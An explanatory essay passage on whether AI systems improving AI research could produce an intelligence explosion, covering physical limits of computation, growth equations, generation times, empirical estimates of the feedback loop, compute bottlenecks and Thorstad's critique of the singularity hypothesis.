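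Developers can also train models on data that other models produce. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains why this works best in mathematics and programming, where a model can write a vast number of problems and keep only the solutions that pass a check. Virtual environments also supply training data for reinforcement learning, since a program can act in them far faster than in the real world. For work without a reliable check, models would have to learn more from less data, which, according to Transformer, will probably require a new kind of method. Optimists expect automated AI researchers to find one. But if these automated researchers need the method before they can do research well, the data shortage will slow their early development.

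### How much room does physics leave?

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip that went on sale in 2024, does about 9 × 10¹⁵ simple four-bit operations a second on 1,000 watts, so each one takes about 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ joules. If an operation had to erase only one bit, chips could become 39 million times as efficient, which is 25 doublings. If it had to erase 1,000 bits, efficiency could double only 15 times.

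Ordinary silicon chips will reach their efficiency limit sooner. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) added up the energy that transistors and the wires between them must use. They estimated that chips could become at most about 200 times as efficient as those of the time, which is fewer than eight doublings. Epoch AI finds that the efficiency of leading AI chips doubles about every two years. At that rate, reaching the limit would take around 15 years.

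Landauer's bound applies to erasure, and a computer that could run every step backwards would not have to erase anything. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that such machines are possible in principle. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) gives a more general limit. A system with energy E can change from one distinguishable state to another at most 2E/πħ times a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by E = mc², so it could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. To reach that rate, a computer would have to turn all its mass into energy, and Lloyd compared its working state to a small piece of the Big Bang.

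| Limit | Possible improvement on a recent chip | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of silicon (Ho and colleagues) | about 200 times | 7 to 8 |
| Landauer's bound at room temperature, one bit per operation | 39 million times | 25 |
| Speed of one kilogram of matter (Lloyd) | 6 × 10³⁴ times | 116 |

All but the first of these limits are very far off, but exponential growth can still reach them quickly. Suppose that all the electricity data centres use today went to chips like the B200. The Sun gives out about 8 × 10¹⁵ times as much power, which adds 53 doublings to the 25 that Landauer's limit allows. A civilisation that quadrupled its compute every year would use up all 78 in 39 years. Growth at today's rate must end within a lifetime unless machines that erase almost nothing turn out to be practical, and it will very probably end much sooner for lack of money or power stations.

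### The loop in which AI improves AI

All of these projections assume that people do the engineering. AI systems might speed it up by designing better chips or by finding algorithms that get more out of existing ones. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported small examples of both from its AlphaEvolve system. AlphaEvolve had found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. It had also sped up part of Gemini's training, cutting the total training time by 1%, and simplified a circuit in an upcoming chip.

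Researchers call this feedback recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and says this hasn't happened yet and is not inevitable. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), examine what would follow if it did. The explosion they describe would come from software alone, without more chips.

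Ord shows how economists model this. They start with an equation from the economist Charles Jones for how research improves a technology A:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort, since twice as many people working at once make less than twice the progress. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out.

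Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI systems do all the research. With C units of compute, the number of AI researchers is L = CA, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute grows slowly enough to count as constant, the factor δC^λ is just a number k, and writing r for 1 + λ − β leaves

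dA/dt = kA^r

Everything depends on whether r exceeds 1, which it does when λ is greater than β. In words, each doubling of the AI workforce must add more to research than the growing difficulty of finding ideas takes away. The time for each doubling of A is 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year:

| Doubling | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
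| 2nd | 1.15 years | 1 year | 0.87 years |
| 10th | 3.5 years | 1 year | 3.4 months |
| 20th | 14 years | 1 year | 26 days |
| All of them | never finished | never finished | 7.7 years |

When r is below 1, A rises without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. When r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially. When r is above 1, A grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite at a fixed date, as in Solomonoff's equations. A small change in r near 1 can therefore completely change the long-run outcome, and nobody can measure λ or β precisely.

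This model includes growth in the number of AI researchers but not in their intelligence. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on improving their own intelligence whenever that was more productive.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The power law is a convenient assumption, so Ord replaces it with dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. Climbing from A to A + dA takes a time dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the date at which A becomes infinite:

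t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level A₀ to infinity

If A grows at the rate f(A), it reaches infinity in a finite time (a finite-time singularity) when the integral of 1/f(A) from its starting value to infinity is finite. For f(A) = A² and a starting value of 1, the integral equals 1, so A reaches infinity after one unit of time. For f(A) = A, the integral is infinite, and A grows only exponentially.

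The function f(A) = A log A lies between these cases. A's growth rate keeps increasing, so A overtakes every exponential, but the integral is still infinite, so A remains finite at every date. The solution is A₀ raised to the power e^t. If A starts at 10, it passes 500 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three. Such an equation could describe a workforce of A researchers whose individual contributions rise with the logarithm of A, because everyone benefits slightly from everyone else's work. Kurzweil proposed it in 2003 for much the same reason, and because it keeps A finite.

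Growth like this falls in a narrow range between exponential growth and a singularity. If log A is squared, for instance, the integral becomes finite. The range is much wider once the model includes the time needed to build each new system.

### Why each round must get shorter

In a differential equation, every improvement feeds back immediately, but real improvements come in rounds, because a new model can't help design its successor until someone has trained it. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

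If every round takes six months, there are 20 rounds in ten years. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite after ten years, however large those amounts are. The same holds if rounds get shorter but never shorter than a day. A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the time per round must shrink towards zero.

The time each round takes must also shrink fast enough. If the nth round takes 1/n years, about 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years, but the total time still grows without limit and there is no singularity. If each round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into twice the length of the first. Ord proves that these models have a singularity exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in A add up to an infinite one. The gains don't have to grow, and may even shrink slowly.

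This moves much of the question from mathematics to engineering. Ord's examples of generation times range from decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, to months for a better training method, to seconds for improving the software around a finished model. The quick loops change only a small part of the system, so they would probably soon run out of improvements. A chip factory takes years to build however clever its designers are, and Ord considers it very unlikely that the generation time of any important loop can approach zero.

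With a minimum generation time, growth would speed up while rounds were getting shorter and then settle down. If each round multiplied A by the same factor, growth would become exponential, at a much steeper rate than today's, and later level off near some ceiling. Ord finds this sequence quite plausible.

An outside observer would struggle to tell which path AI was on. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), which is always finite, even though the early figures would look like the start of a hyperbola. Whether there is a singularity depends on how f behaves at every level up to infinity, and measurements cover only a short range.

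### Where growth could stop

Ord lists several kinds of ceiling:

- **Intelligence itself.** A perfect reasoner would still need experiments, could lose unbalanced games and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead.
- **Resources.** With perfect software and hardware, a machine that had all of the Sun's power would remain far behind one that had a galaxy's, and spreading through the galaxy is slow.
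- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of its compute than some other design.
- **Training data.** Some skills may depend on information that nobody has recorded, including things people can't put into words.
- **The starting point.** The first self-improving system may have a limitation that it can't overcome.

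An intelligence explosion could end at any of these levels, and two explosions might end at different ones, though people who discuss the idea tend to assume that it would end at the first and produce something close to a perfect reasoner. Even if intelligence had no upper limit, a limit on silicon would matter within a couple of decades.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Using the equations requires measuring how much AI improves AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper by nine economists, two of them at METR, makes a first attempt. It estimates that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. A 2.7-fold increase in compute adds about 6.5 points. At 15% a point, an improvement in algorithms would raise research productivity by roughly the same proportion, which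 would bring the next improvement sooner.

The paper compares this threshold with a claim that AI had made research four times as productive. Even that figure, which is very likely too high according to the paper, comes to only 9% a point. Doubting it is reasonable, because people judge their own productivity badly. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster.

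Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more pessimistic and thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If the threshold is 15%, the present gain would be only 1.5% to 3% a point. His chart links to an economic paper on self-improvement for its model, so his estimate may not be independent of the economists' work. He still expects very rapid progress, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. Garicano and Imas also fitted a model of the loop and, Noahpinion reports, concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

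Davidson is more optimistic about the loop's strength. In 2025 he and Tom Houlden estimated how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, a number that equals λ/β in Jones's equation. They put it between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, just high enough for explosive growth. They gave a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and a 20% chance of more than ten. Their range includes values at which the loop dies out as well as values at which it explodes, so the estimate is a much better reason to take an explosion seriously than to expect one.

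The disagreement is partly about timing. Naam and the economists measure a loop in which people still do much of the work, while Davidson and Houlden ask what happens after people stop doing it. A loop that is weak while people slow down each round can become stronger once they no longer do. Two of the economists stress in a note for METR (2026) that their calibration is very loose. They consider several factors that might make an acceleration fade, including shortages of data, compute and experiments, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

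METR investigated Anthropic, where the loop is already running, and found no significant bottlenecks to further progress and some signs that AI systems working on their own would soon contribute more, according to The Indian Express. Employees' estimates of their own productivity had doubled within a few months. That doubling meets the 15% threshold only if the index rose by no more than about five points over the same period. At 1.9 times the public index's usual 14 points a year, a five-point rise takes a little over two months. So even these self-reports, which are probably inflated, don't clearly put the loop above the threshold.

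Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, says AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee, reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Critics cited there reply that the company's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' abilities. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but not growth in the compute used for experiments and for running AI assistants. Because METR's report is redacted in places, outsiders cannot settle whether that other compute explains the faster progress.

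Dwarkesh Patel expects a sudden change. In a passage quoted by Noahpinion, he argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which models went from hopeless to superhuman in a few years, because both reward enormous persistence in picking up easy gains. Some AI research does resemble mathematics in this way, such as making a program run faster without changing its output. But a proof checker takes almost no computing power to run, whereas testing whether a new training method works on a large model can take months and thousands of chips.

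### Would scarce compute stop the loop?

If AI researchers multiply but the chips for their experiments don't, the extra researchers may have little to do. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that research output Y depends on labour L and experimental compute K in the following way:

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

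The elasticity is then 1/(1 − ρ). With compute fixed at one unit, the output is:

| AI labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 2,550 |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips is 0.5, unlimited labour can at most double output when the supply of chips is fixed. Any elasticity below 1 puts a similar limit on output. Above 1, labour can make up for the missing chips, for example by choosing experiments more carefully.

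Parker Whitfill, one of the nine economists, and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave an elasticity of about 2.6, so labour could replace compute. Their second model assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading models of the day, so experiments become more expensive as models grow. It gave an elasticity close to zero, which would stop a loop that relied on software alone.

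The answer depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching to transformers helped large models far more than small ones, which suggests that small experiments sometimes can't. But better algorithms also let experiments need less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. Data from four companies over 11 years are too limited to decide the question, and even under the pessimistic result, the loop can continue at the pace new chips arrive.

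### Thorstad's case against the hypothesis

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to the growth assumptions behind the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that the claim is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence, not that it is impossible. The strongest versions are extraordinary. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

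Fast growth in the past is poor evidence for forecasts of unbounded growth. In 1960 researchers fitted a hyperbola to world population data, and the curve went to infinity in 2026. Thorstad points out that demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

He is doubtful partly because good ideas become harder to find. The research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. He argues that this difficulty is inherent in the problem, so replacing human researchers with machines won't remove it, and that it compounds over many rounds of improvement.

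Jones's equation already includes this effect as β, so the question is how large β is. Over those years, research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of transistor counts. Had the researchers been programs running on those chips, their number would have grown much faster than the task required. In Thorstad's example, then, ideas became much harder to find, but not nearly hard enough to prevent a loop. The example doesn't account for the cost of the factories, though, and transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom.

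His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. Mining, building factories and generating electricity are all slow, and any one of them is enough to slow a loop that depends on hardware. A bottleneck in software research would have the same effect, and the gap between how productive Anthropic's employees feel and how fast its models improve suggests that there is one. Ord notes that a steady tenfold speedup would still bring a decade of progress every year, along with many of the dangers of an explosion, even without a singularity.

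Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites the study by Thompson and colleagues, in which exponential growth in compute brought roughly linear gains. A 2018 post from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, makes the same observation about chess and builds a model on it. If machines' skill at designing machines rises only with the logarithm of their intelligence, A, then dA/dt is proportional to log A, and intelligence after time T grows like T log T, only slightly faster than linearly.

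This would rule out an explosion if designing machines were like chess, but the chess gains look linear only on the Elo scale. Moreover, the loop requires only that improvements speed up the next round of research, which a chess program's Elo rating doesn't measure. The post's author admits that nobody can know whether machine design is like chess, and puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion.

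Thorstad finds that its defenders haven't met that burden. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Turing, who was only slightly more able than an average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, and that many people more intelligent than Turing could not have done what he did. Both criticisms seem right. Bostrom's more detailed arguments describe plausible improvements, such as training on larger collections of text, but Thorstad sees no sign in them that the gains would continue through many orders of magnitude.

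His argument is much weaker against forecasts that don't need so many. An AI system could far surpass every human researcher after a few years of unusually fast progress, then level off because chips or data were scarce. Such a system would meet Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, even though the growth that produced it was neither hyperbolic nor sustained.
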